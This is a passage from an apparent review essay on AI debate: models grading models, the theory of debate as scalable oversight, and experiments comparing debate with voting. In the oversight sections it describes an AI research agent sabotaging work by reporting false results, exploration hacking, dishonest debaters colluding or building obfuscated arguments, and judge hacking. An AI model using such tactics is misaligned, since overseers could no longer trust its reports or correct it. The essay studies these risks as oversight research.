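All the roles use GPT-4o mini. On Chinese-to-English translation, the system scored 0.808 on a combined measure of agreement with human annotators, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.784 for the same model with a single prompt. Debate contributed little to this gain. The score fell to 0.802 without the second step and to 0.767 without the division into four kinds of error.

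Feng and colleagues also tried debate designs from other studies on the single prompt's error lists, and all of them did worse than no debate. The framework from Tian Liang's team at Tsinghua and Tencent scored 0.665, and two versions of a design from research on oversight debate scored 0.728 and 0.712. Feng's team suspects that these designs did worse because the debaters had to argue about too many kinds of error at once.

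Debating only the severity of errors did help, and the instructions may explain why. The single-prompt graders tended to rate errors as more serious than the human annotators did. In the debate, one side starts with every error marked minor, and both sides are told to prefer "minor" when in doubt. Some of the small gain may therefore come from a push towards leniency, which a single grader's prompt could also provide.

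Roles can also push a panel away from human scores. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Soongsil and Yonsei universities in South Korea, paired a strict grader with a lenient one and averaged their final scores. On 600 Korean essays, human scores averaged 3.49 out of 5 and a single model grader's averaged 3.35. The pair's averaged 2.90 because the strict grader dominated the exchange. Rank correlation with human scores was 0.504 for the single grader, 0.424 for the strict and lenient pair, and 0.451 for two graders with the same neutral instructions. This is the opposite of ChatEval's finding about roles. Both results could hold if the effect depends on which roles are used. A psychologist and a scientist may notice different things, whereas a strict and a lenient grader differ mainly in the score they are inclined to give.

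The strongest evidence for discussion comes from a larger dataset in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from institutions including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It describes a system that grades whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request is safe. The system first selects five safety considerations relevant to the case. A critic then argues that the reply is dangerous, a defender offers a more innocent reading, and a judge scores the risk from 1 to 10.

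They measured agreement on 11,100 human-labelled replies with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. If two graders agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share e by luck,

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

With the small model Qwen3-14B in the debating and judging roles, kappa was 0.571 without debate, 0.696 after one round and 0.733 after three. It fell slightly to 0.726 after four rounds and 0.722 after five. GPT-4o as a single grader reached 0.759 but cost about twice as much per case. The gain from 0.571 to 0.733 is too large to be explained by a handful of questions, and it makes a good case for using debate to improve a cheap grader. However, three rounds cost over three times as much as grading without debate, so the comparison does not show that debate was the best use of the extra computation.

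This setup has two sides and a judge, but it is not oversight debate, because the same model serves as judge and debaters and the aim is to reproduce human labels cheaply. Lin and colleagues recommend such graders for sorting cases and comparing models, but not as substitutes for human oversight when the stakes are high.

Debate appears twice in Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' *Auto-Arena* (2024), which ranks chatbots. The lead author was at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and did the work as an intern at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, so the paper is only partly Chinese research. Two chatbots answer a question, criticise each other and pose follow-up questions. A committee of five models then discusses which chatbot won and votes. For nine chatbots, the ranking's correlation with one based on public votes was 91.67% when the committee discussed before voting and 88.33% when it did not.

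That difference could come from one or two swaps between neighbouring chatbots. Rank correlation for n items is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between an item's positions in the two rankings. With nine chatbots, the squared gaps add up to 14 at a score of 88.33% and to 10 at 91.67%. Discussion also raised the rate at which two committee members agreed from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% found among human annotators on another test. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a sign of human-level judgment, but models can also agree on a wrong answer.

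In *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University, Huawei and ByteDance, people debate and a model grades them. The model reads the speeches one at a time, keeps separate notes on arguments, sources and language, and combines them into a verdict. It does not write any set of notes in response to another, so this is not discussion in ChatEval's sense. On 22 competition debates with four teams each, ChatGPT named a winning team 51.5% of the time with this method, while GPT-4 did so 34.8% of the time from the full transcripts. However, 16 of the debates had two winning teams, so a random guess would be right 43% of the time. The opening opposition team won 16 of the 22 debates, so a grader that always named it would have scored 73%.

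### Human verdicts as the answer key

All these systems treat human verdicts as the standard to match, whereas debate for oversight is meant to improve those verdicts, so experiments on the two can show different things.

For some questions the human verdict is a reasonable standard. Whether a short or long answer about stress is more helpful depends on what readers want, and no further fact could prove them all wrong. Even then, human judges can disagree. The three annotators' scores on FairEval's 80 questions correspond to 55, 56 and 61 matches with the majority, or 172 in total. If every question had a majority, two matches per question would account for 160, so all three annotators agreed on only 12 questions. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which uses a modified ChatEval, had five students judge whether proposed solutions to practical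 problems were feasible, safe and effective. The kappa between pairs of students ranged from 0.11 to 0.35.

Other questions have answers that do not depend on the annotators, and there agreement can mislead. Suppose each question has two possible verdicts and annotators are right on a share q of them. A model grader is right on a share r of the questions they got right, and on a share s of those they got wrong. Then

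accuracy = qr + (1 − q)s

agreement = qr + (1 − q)(1 − s).

Raising s increases accuracy and lowers agreement by the same amount. If q = 0.8 and r = 0.9, a grader that repeats most of the annotators' mistakes (s = 0.2) has 88% agreement and 76% accuracy, while one that avoids most of them (s = 0.8) has 76% agreement and 88% accuracy. A test of agreement would pick the less accurate grader. It would also have penalized a grader that accepted the correct answer to the circle puzzle, 4, because the official key gave a different answer.

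One of Feng and colleagues' examples shows how this can happen. A Chinese review of a watch ends by saying that it suits the wearer and makes an impressive gift, but the English translation omits this remark. The first grader listed the omission as a major error. It also listed a clumsy phrase about a diamond as a major mistranslation, with less justification. The debate reduced both to minor errors, and the final score was −4. The human annotators also gave −4, but for four awkward words, and did not mark the omission. Feng and colleagues present the case as a success. The debate did correct one exaggerated complaint, but it also played down a real fault that a person reading only the English could not have noticed, and the matching score hides this.

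In another example, the annotators gave a translation −56 and the system gave it −2. Feng and colleagues conclude that the annotators were wrong, and many of the marked errors, such as the pronouns "she" and "her", look unjustified. But the Chinese means that a customer can never reach a certain representative, while the English reads "You never get in touch with the Commissioner". The annotators marked "never get" as a mistranslation, which seems fair, but the system found only two minor errors of style and terminology. Neither score is a safe guide for someone who reads no Chinese and needs to be told the difference between "cannot reach" and "never get in touch with".

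The way researchers collect labels can also hide shared mistakes. Lin and colleagues sent a reply for a second human review when the scores from the first annotator, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model spanned more than two points. If all three made the same mistake, the reply did not get a second review. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's verdicts on the 16 least consistent FairEval questions with the annotators' majority opinion. GPT-4's score rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, above the average annotator's 71.7%. But the majority opinion was also the answer key, so those 16 verdicts were correct by definition.

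*Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (Chern, Chern et al., 2024) comes closer to giving a person a supervisory role. The lead author was at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States and worked with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They wanted a cheap way to check model graders on new tasks, since crowd workers, they warn, may be inaccurate on complex ones. In their system, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo discuss which of two answers is better. If they cannot agree, a person reads their assessments and decides.

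Human experts then judged the same pairs of answers, making 30 comparisons for each pair of chatbots on each kind of task. On mathematics, the system agreed with them on 77% to 87% of comparisons, and GPT-4-turbo alone on 60% to 77%. On brainstorming, the system's advantage was less consistent, and for one pair of chatbots GPT-4-turbo alone did slightly better. These figures measure how well the whole procedure matches the experts, but they don't show whether the models' arguments helped the person who read them. That person never sees cases where the three models agree, even if all three are wrong.

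## The theory of debate as oversight

Oversight debate rewards each debater for exposing the other's mistakes, whereas grading models that all agree on a wrong verdict have no incentive to object. Irving and colleagues base the method on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, a debater trained to win will learn to tell the truth, because a lie gives its opponent something to attack. The judge could then reward correct answers without being able to work them out.

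### Why lying should be harder

Irving and colleagues illustrate the claim with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer to the judge. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of passports, but each reply brings up the fact that matters most at that point. A full comparison would also cover beaches, seasons and much else. The debate follows only one line of argument, but that line is good evidence about the rest if both sides always choose their best reply. Similarly, an amateur who cannot assess a professional's moves in Go can still count the score at the end.

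The rules are meant to favour honesty. A debater can win by exposing one flaw, however many other points its opponent has made, so a liar must defend everything it says. Debaters also choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so no debater has to lie. The debates are for training, and a trained model can later answer questions without debating.

### The formula game

To make the idea precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple computer program. For example, Alice defends and Bob denies the statement "there is an x such that for every y, the formula holds", where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Alice chooses x, Bob sees her choice and chooses y, and the judge evaluates the formula. Alice wins if it holds.

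Suppose the formula is "x = y". The statement is false, since no single x equals both 0 and 1. Whatever Alice chooses, Bob chooses the other value and wins. If the formula is "x = 1 or y = 0", the statement is true, and Alice wins by choosing 1. In both games, the player who is right can force a win.

Debate saves the judge more work as the number of variables grows. With 20 variables there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible assignments, but the players make only 20 moves, and the judge reads those and evaluates the formula once.

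Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by the resources needed to solve them. In the table, H is the judge's program and q is the question. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| What the judge does | Form of the question | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) | P |
| Checks one proposed answer | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Checks an answer and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
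| Judges a debate whose length can grow with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

P contains the problems a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains everything a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula game. Irving and colleagues conclude that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE, even though the judge works in polynomial time.

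The game with "x = y" shows why the result needs optimal play, a reliable judge and zero-sum rewards. If Bob carelessly copies Alice's choice, the formula holds and Alice wins with a false statement. She also wins if the judge evaluates the formula wrongly. If both players earn a reward for agreeing, Bob has a reason to copy her on purpose. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but nobody has a definition of honesty that a judge could apply in advance, and the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent. They describe the link to complexity classes as an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE.

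"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, taking turns to reveal pixels. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images, compared with 59.4% accuracy when the pixels were random. When the dishonest player could change its claimed digit during the game, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. The players were search programs that could try out moves on the judge, and they could not misreport a pixel. The experiment therefore supports debate where nobody can fake the evidence, but did not test whether training makes a debater honest.

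### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are up to 2²⁰, and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and after 20 rounds the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime. But Bob has to be able to count primes, because he couldn't choose a half if he knew only that the total was wrong.

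In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe finding obfuscated arguments in debates between people about physics. These are long arguments for a false conclusion, with an error that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for them, though they had already fixed several other dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous term and later picking whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy for that tactic was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it used the term. The copy does not know how the debate continued, so it cannot fit its answer to later events.

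They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, and the honest debater presents the test with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and so has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. A debater who could always tell which was false could narrow the range down to a factor, but no one knows an efficient way to factor such numbers. The dishonest debater can say that the honest proof also has a mistake somewhere.

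The two arguments look much alike to the judge, because every step of one is correct and so is almost every step of the other. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA argument would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that kind. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart, and they describe how to build them. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, argues from it, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten are all true is 1 in 1,024, so the debater is almost certainly relying on a false one but does not know which. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every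 physics question they were studying. They give worked examples but no measured success rate, so how often trained models would find the tactic remains open.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if the debaters would be able to find any flaw in it, or if the argument would still hold despite a few flaws. Experts are often justifiably confident of things they could not prove to a layperson in this way. A physicist, for example, may recognise the right approach from long experience without having a short argument for it.

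### Writing the argument out in full

One response to obfuscated arguments is to make the debater write down every step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out all her reasoning in steps that a person could check. Bob then points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. An obfuscated argument no longer works, because Bob can go through all the steps. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. An honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and it can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

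In the simplest version, the number of human judgments does not depend on the argument's length. But people disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judgments that vary. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that a human rater would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, several raters examine the study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them call it flawed.

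Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long argument, so the proof needs a Lipschitz condition. Under this condition, if the probability of each human judgment changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of human judgments needed grows with K². For a fragile argument, K can be as large as the number of steps, and then the method doesn't save any human work.

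A constant number of human judgments can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires millions of samples of human judgment on one disputed step. Proofs like this are rarely designed to give small constants, so the figure doesn't predict how many samples would be needed in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the number would be small.

The more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out her whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a human can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system itself can follow a short version. A debater defending a large computer program, for instance, would have to justify every part of it in advance. Recursive debate avoids this by expanding only the disputed parts, but this also makes obfuscation possible.

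### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

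Suppose Alice's argument needs ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to name it and would usually fail. Now he can say that one of the ten is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. This already implies that Alice's argument fails. If she picks a subclaim at random, bets that 90% is too low and has a person check it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is

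0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice can gain an advantage only if she knows something about the flaw's location that Bob's estimate leaves out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice cannot reliably tell from the truth. To do this he needs a multiple of her computation, and the bound on what he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each level must have only a few subclaims.

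An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument, and the argument must be stable. Stability means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. In one example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because ten separate 10% risks can add up to 100%.

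In training, an honest Alice can count on an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the recursion. At a depth of three, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The smaller the reward, the more computation Bob needs to keep a dishonest Alice from earning as much. But if researchers set ρ too low for Alice's argument, Bob can defeat it even when it is correct by casting slight doubt on every step.

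Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that limitation because the protocol errs on the safe side, rejecting a true answer instead of accepting a false one. But Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about physics could also run to dozens of steps, many of them essential. Prover-estimator debate cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, and it discourages both. An earlier preprint also defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error.

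### From a theorem to a safety case

A proof about a game does not establish that a particular AI system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and runs it in an offline data centre, which is reset after each task. The developer must defend four claims:

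1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. The first could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to rule this out, though they list several ideas. They also assume that prover-estimator debate or something like it deals with obfuscation, and that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. They do not think a developer could make a strong safety case of this kind today.

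The fourth claim is the reason for the narrow setting. An error rate is a useful guarantee if one bad answer can do only limited damage, but much less useful for a system that could cause a disaster with a single action.

### The judge's time and the judge's mistakes

Human attention is limited, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this in bits, each a 0 or 1. For example, a computation might have 2²⁰ logic gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, two for its inputs and one for its output. These 23 bits are enough to settle a debate with a transcript of more than a million bits. In general, the judge needs to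 read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation with s gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for an input of n bits, the problems debate can decide efficiently are essentially those a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. However, they assume all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find the faulty gate and obfuscation never arises. Checking a logic gate is also far easier than deciding whether a medical study is flawed.

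The theorems are even less informative about judges who make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate define correctness by human judgment. If every rater makes the same error, the error counts as the truth. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate allows human answers to vary at random, but leaves open what happens when people are wrong about particular questions.

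A majority vote can correct judges' random errors, but not a misconception they all share. If 101 judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time. Recursive debate can make systematic errors like a shared misconception more damaging, because a debater helps choose which step the judge sees. A judge who misjudges one step in a thousand would rarely go wrong on randomly chosen steps, but a dishonest debater could steer towards that step every time. In the circle puzzle, that step might be the one from the distance rolled to the number of turns.

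Voudouris, Witte and Akata studied this weakness in 2026 under the name "judge hacking". Carro and colleagues report that the three showed how systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Recognising a bias may not be enough to resist it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 8 of the 13 human judges whose comments alluded to a debater's bias still sided with that debater, about the same share as among judges whose comments mentioned no flaw.

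### Why the theorems do not cover multi-agent debate

All these results concern debaters that play a zero-sum game well, and the plan is to produce such debaters by training them on the game's rewards. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues, who built ChatEval, trained any debaters. They prompted existing models, which received no penalty for losing the argument. A debater that accepts a worse answer resembles Bob copying Alice's choice in the formula game. No theorem guarantees that a prompted model will try to refute a false answer, though it may well refute one.

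Telling the models to win would not close the gap, because an instruction cannot ensure that a model plays well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that debate assumes a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. But developers usually build most of a model's abilities first and adjust its behaviour afterwards.

The judge's role also differs. In the theorems, a limited judge answers a small question, such as whether one step is correct, and the rules ensure that this answer settles the debate. In Liang and colleagues' standard set-up, the judge is the same model as the debaters, so it is no weaker than they are, and the rules don't reduce the dispute to a step it can check reliably. ChatEval has no separate judge, and its graders vote or average their scores.

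Other multi-agent systems, such as that of Xiong and colleagues, aim for consensus. Agreement among their agents is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than an opponent's failure to object in a zero-sum debate, because that opponent would have gained by finding an error. But the failure to object is only good evidence if the opponent was able to find errors.

The theorems do not apply to much of the experimental work on oversight debate, for some of the same reasons. For example, Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters either.

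## Whether debate among models beats voting

No theorem shows that prompted models reach better answers by arguing, so the case for multi-agent debate depends on experimental results. A debate uses several times as much compute as a single answer, so the fair test is whether it beats self-consistency, a vote among independently sampled answers, with the same amount of compute.

### Counting the cost

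In Liang and colleagues' framework, two debaters and a judge each write once per round. A full three-round debate takes nine model calls, so a fair comparison is with a vote among at least nine samples.

Counting calls understates the cost, because the participants also read what came before. Suppose the question has length Q, every message has length C, and each call rereads all the earlier messages. The nine calls then write 9C and read

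9Q + (0 + 1 + … + 8)C = 9Q + 36C.

Nine independent samples also require 9C of output, but only 9Q of input. If an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token, the debate's extra 36C of input costs as much as generating nine more answers. For a short question, it is therefore fair to compare the debate with a vote among about 18 samples.

On the translation test, the judge ended most debates after one round, which takes three calls. On the counter-intuitive arithmetic questions, debate produced 2.46 times as much output, so a vote over three samples would be a roughly fair comparison. Voting scored 29.5% and debate scored 37.0%, but Liang and colleagues do not say how many samples the vote used. They also set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0 in their experiments. If they did so for the vote as well, its samples would have been almost identical.

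More samples might not have closed the gap, because voting selects whichever answer the model gives most often. On a question with two possible answers, the majority of nine samples is right 73% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only 10% of the time if each has a 30% chance. Extra votes would often have lowered accuracy on questions chosen because the tempting answer is wrong, so debate's gain on them may well be real.

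### Tests on ordinary questions

A single worked example in the prompt can help as much as a discussion among models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-3.5 on 100 commonsense questions, 100 grade-school mathematics problems and 460 logic puzzles. Discussions lasted up to three rounds. The table shows average accuracy across the three tests.

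| Method | Without an example | With an example |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one answer | 67.4% | 75.6% |
| Du and colleagues' debate, three copies | 71.7% | 73.9% |
| Wang and colleagues' own group discussion, six copies | 70.8% | 74.5% |
| Liang and colleagues' debate | 63.4% | 70.0% |

Without the worked example, debate among three copies of the model scored four points higher than the single model. Adding the example raised the single model's score by eight points and eliminated that lead, with a fraction of the computation. But a person has to provide the example, which is not always possible, and the study did not test voting. The most common error in the discussions was that a model with the right answer switched to a wrong one from the others.

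Zhang, Cui and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025). They tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, limited each debate to about six model calls, and counted a win only when the difference was statistically significant. None of the five methods beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and the framework of Liang and colleagues never beat it. Voting did better still in most cases. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) had reached a similar conclusion, mainly on medical questions.

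Some of the scores for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, were as follows.

| Method | Multi-subject exam | Grade-school mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 80.7% | 93.6% | 72.9% |
| Vote among step-by-step answers | 82.1% | 95.7% | 74.0% |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.7% | 94.9% | 75.4% |
| Chan and colleagues' ChatEval | 79.1% | 93.6% | 69.4% |
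| Liang and colleagues' debate | 75.5% | 90.9% | 51.9% |

The 21-point loss in the last row is unsurprising. GPT-4o-mini's first answer to a competition problem is usually right, so a debater that must disagree mostly attacks correct answers.

The other losses are less clear. Unlike the baselines, the debaters in Du and colleagues' method and in ChatEval were not instructed to reason step by step. Adding the instruction improved both methods, so part of their deficit came from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also write that Du and colleagues' method scored below a single step-by-step answer on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but in their own results it scored higher on both mathematics tests.

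*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that voting scored higher than debate, even when debate used more computation. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks. The researchers took a vote either immediately, which required five model calls, or after further rounds in which the copies read one another's answers. Two such rounds among all five copies bring the total to 15 calls. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the immediate vote averaged 76.9% and the best of nine debate settings averaged 73.8%. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

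Much of the gap between debate and voting with Qwen came from mathematics. On the five other benchmarks, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and voting averaged 69.1%. With Llama, voting still led on these benchmarks, by 66.1% to 64.7%. The two methods were roughly level outside mathematics, but debate used at least three times as much compute.

Whether debate or voting scores higher can also depend on how a script extracts the final answer from a model's reply. When Choi and colleagues had Qwen state its answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% on grade-school mathematics and debate scored 88.7%. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' study, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. Some of debate's early gains over voting may therefore come from correct answers that a script failed to extract.

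Debate can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten line-ups of three debaters drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each line-up debated for two rounds on samples of 100 questions from three benchmarks, which covered commonsense questions, grade-school mathematics and a multi-subject exam. Compared with a vote on the debaters' first answers, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on commonsense questions. Grade-school mathematics was the exception, with gains in six of ten cases. The largest loss, from 40.0% to 28.0%, came when one copy of Llama debated two of Mistral on the multi-subject exam.

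Debaters in this experiment changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to do so when no other debater agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues then told the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases they became more frequent.

### Why more rounds may change nothing

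Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for debate's weak results. In their model, each copy holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, each copy adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose that five copies each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five will answer correctly, which raises the weights to 6 and 4. The probability is still 0.6. If four happen to answer correctly, it rises to 0.7, and if only two do, it falls to 0.5. In general, if the weights add up to s and a copy reads n answers, each right with probability p, the expected new probability is

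(ps + np) / (s + n) = p.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. In this model, debate changes beliefs but does not move them towards the truth on average.

Debate can even make a vote slightly worse. In the example, the accuracy of the five copies' majority answer falls from 68.3% to 66.7% after one round of debate, because an unlucky round misleads all five at once.

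The proof assumes that the models each copy reads hold, on average, the same belief as that copy. This is true of identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail when each copy reads only some of the others or when the models differ. Choi and colleagues show that when different models all read one another, the group's pooled belief still stays the same on average, provided every model starts with the same total weight.

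A more important assumption is that the copies only count answers, so an answer backed by a sound proof influences them no more than a guess. The theorem applies to debaters that ignore one another's arguments, and only experiments can show how much actual debaters do so.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Choi and colleagues found that the debating copies' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from the first round to the fifth on most benchmarks, but Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. This comparison leaves out the effect of the first round. Qwen answered 81.4% of the arithmetic questions correctly alone, but the debating copies averaged 54.0% after one round. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) reports that, in standard debate with an even smaller Qwen model, a second round changed five of six scores by 1.2 points or less but raised the arithmetic score from 63.5% to 72.0%.

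If the model is roughly right, debate needs a way to make correct answers last longer than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first used the answer key to freeze each copy's answer once it was correct. Qwen then reached 82.9% after five rounds of debate, but the key isn't available in practice. They also tried two rules that favour the current majority's answer, which reached 76.3% at best, just short of the 76.9% from voting without debate.

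### Different models, targeted advice and training

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an obvious improvement is to mix models. Zhang and colleagues sent each call at random to either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. Du and colleagues' debate method then averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% with only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% with only Llama. However, GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks without debate, giving a single step-by-step answer.

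Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they compared methods at equal cost. In their main experiment, two different models check whether a response from GPT-4 contains an error. If their first verdicts differ, they hold a collaborative debate, in which both try to inform the judge. The researchers scored the verdicts with

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R),

where P is the share of flagged responses that really contain an error and R is the share of errors flagged. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.5 together, while GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone. The debate beat self-consistency with 14 samples at the same cost in tokens. It also beat a vote among 28 samples from the two models.

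This is a win over voting, but F2 gives much more weight to finding errors than to avoiding false alarms. On one of the three tasks, the pair's published scores imply that it flagged every error and that 36% of its flags were false. A vote that flagged a response whenever any sample found an error might also do well on this measure. In mathematics, the method had no clear advantage. With 16 calls and two small models, it scored 90.6% on grade-school problems, against 90.8% for self-consistency with the better model. On 30 competition problems, it solved six and self-consistency solved four.

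Another reply is that standard debate involves little debating, because each model sees the others' answers and revises its own without having to examine a particular argument. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, add a step called TrueMAD, in which every debater writes separate advice to each of the others before they revise. In this advice, a debater can defend a sound step, point out an error or ask a question.

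With Qwen3-30B-A3B, TrueMAD raised the debaters' average accuracy from 29.8% to 35.4% on 90 competition mathematics problems, and from 54.1% to 58.0% on graduate-level science questions. It also made revisions more selective. Without TrueMAD, a wrong answer on the mathematics problems was 0.85 times as likely to become right as a right answer was to become wrong, and with it, 1.96 times as likely.

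Four debaters write 20 answers over five rounds, and TrueMAD adds 48 pieces of advice, which makes 68 calls per question. To check whether the extra calls explained the gain, Bao and colleagues used the same number for general notes about the group's answers or for self-criticism. These alternatives scored 31.5% and 33.3% on the mathematics problems, so targeting the advice seems to matter. But 68 calls could instead produce 68 independent answers, and the main comparisons do not include a vote of that size.

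Training could go further by teaching a model to respond to the quality of an argument instead of the number of models that agree. If developers reward the answer a model gives after reading a debate, training should reinforce both accepting sound corrections and resisting unsound ones. Wynn and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which models trained as answerers and critics outperformed untrained debaters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) pursue the idea in *Prepare Reasoning Language Models for Multi-Agent Debate with Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning*. A fair test of such training would compare the debaters with a vote among samples from a model given as much ordinary training.

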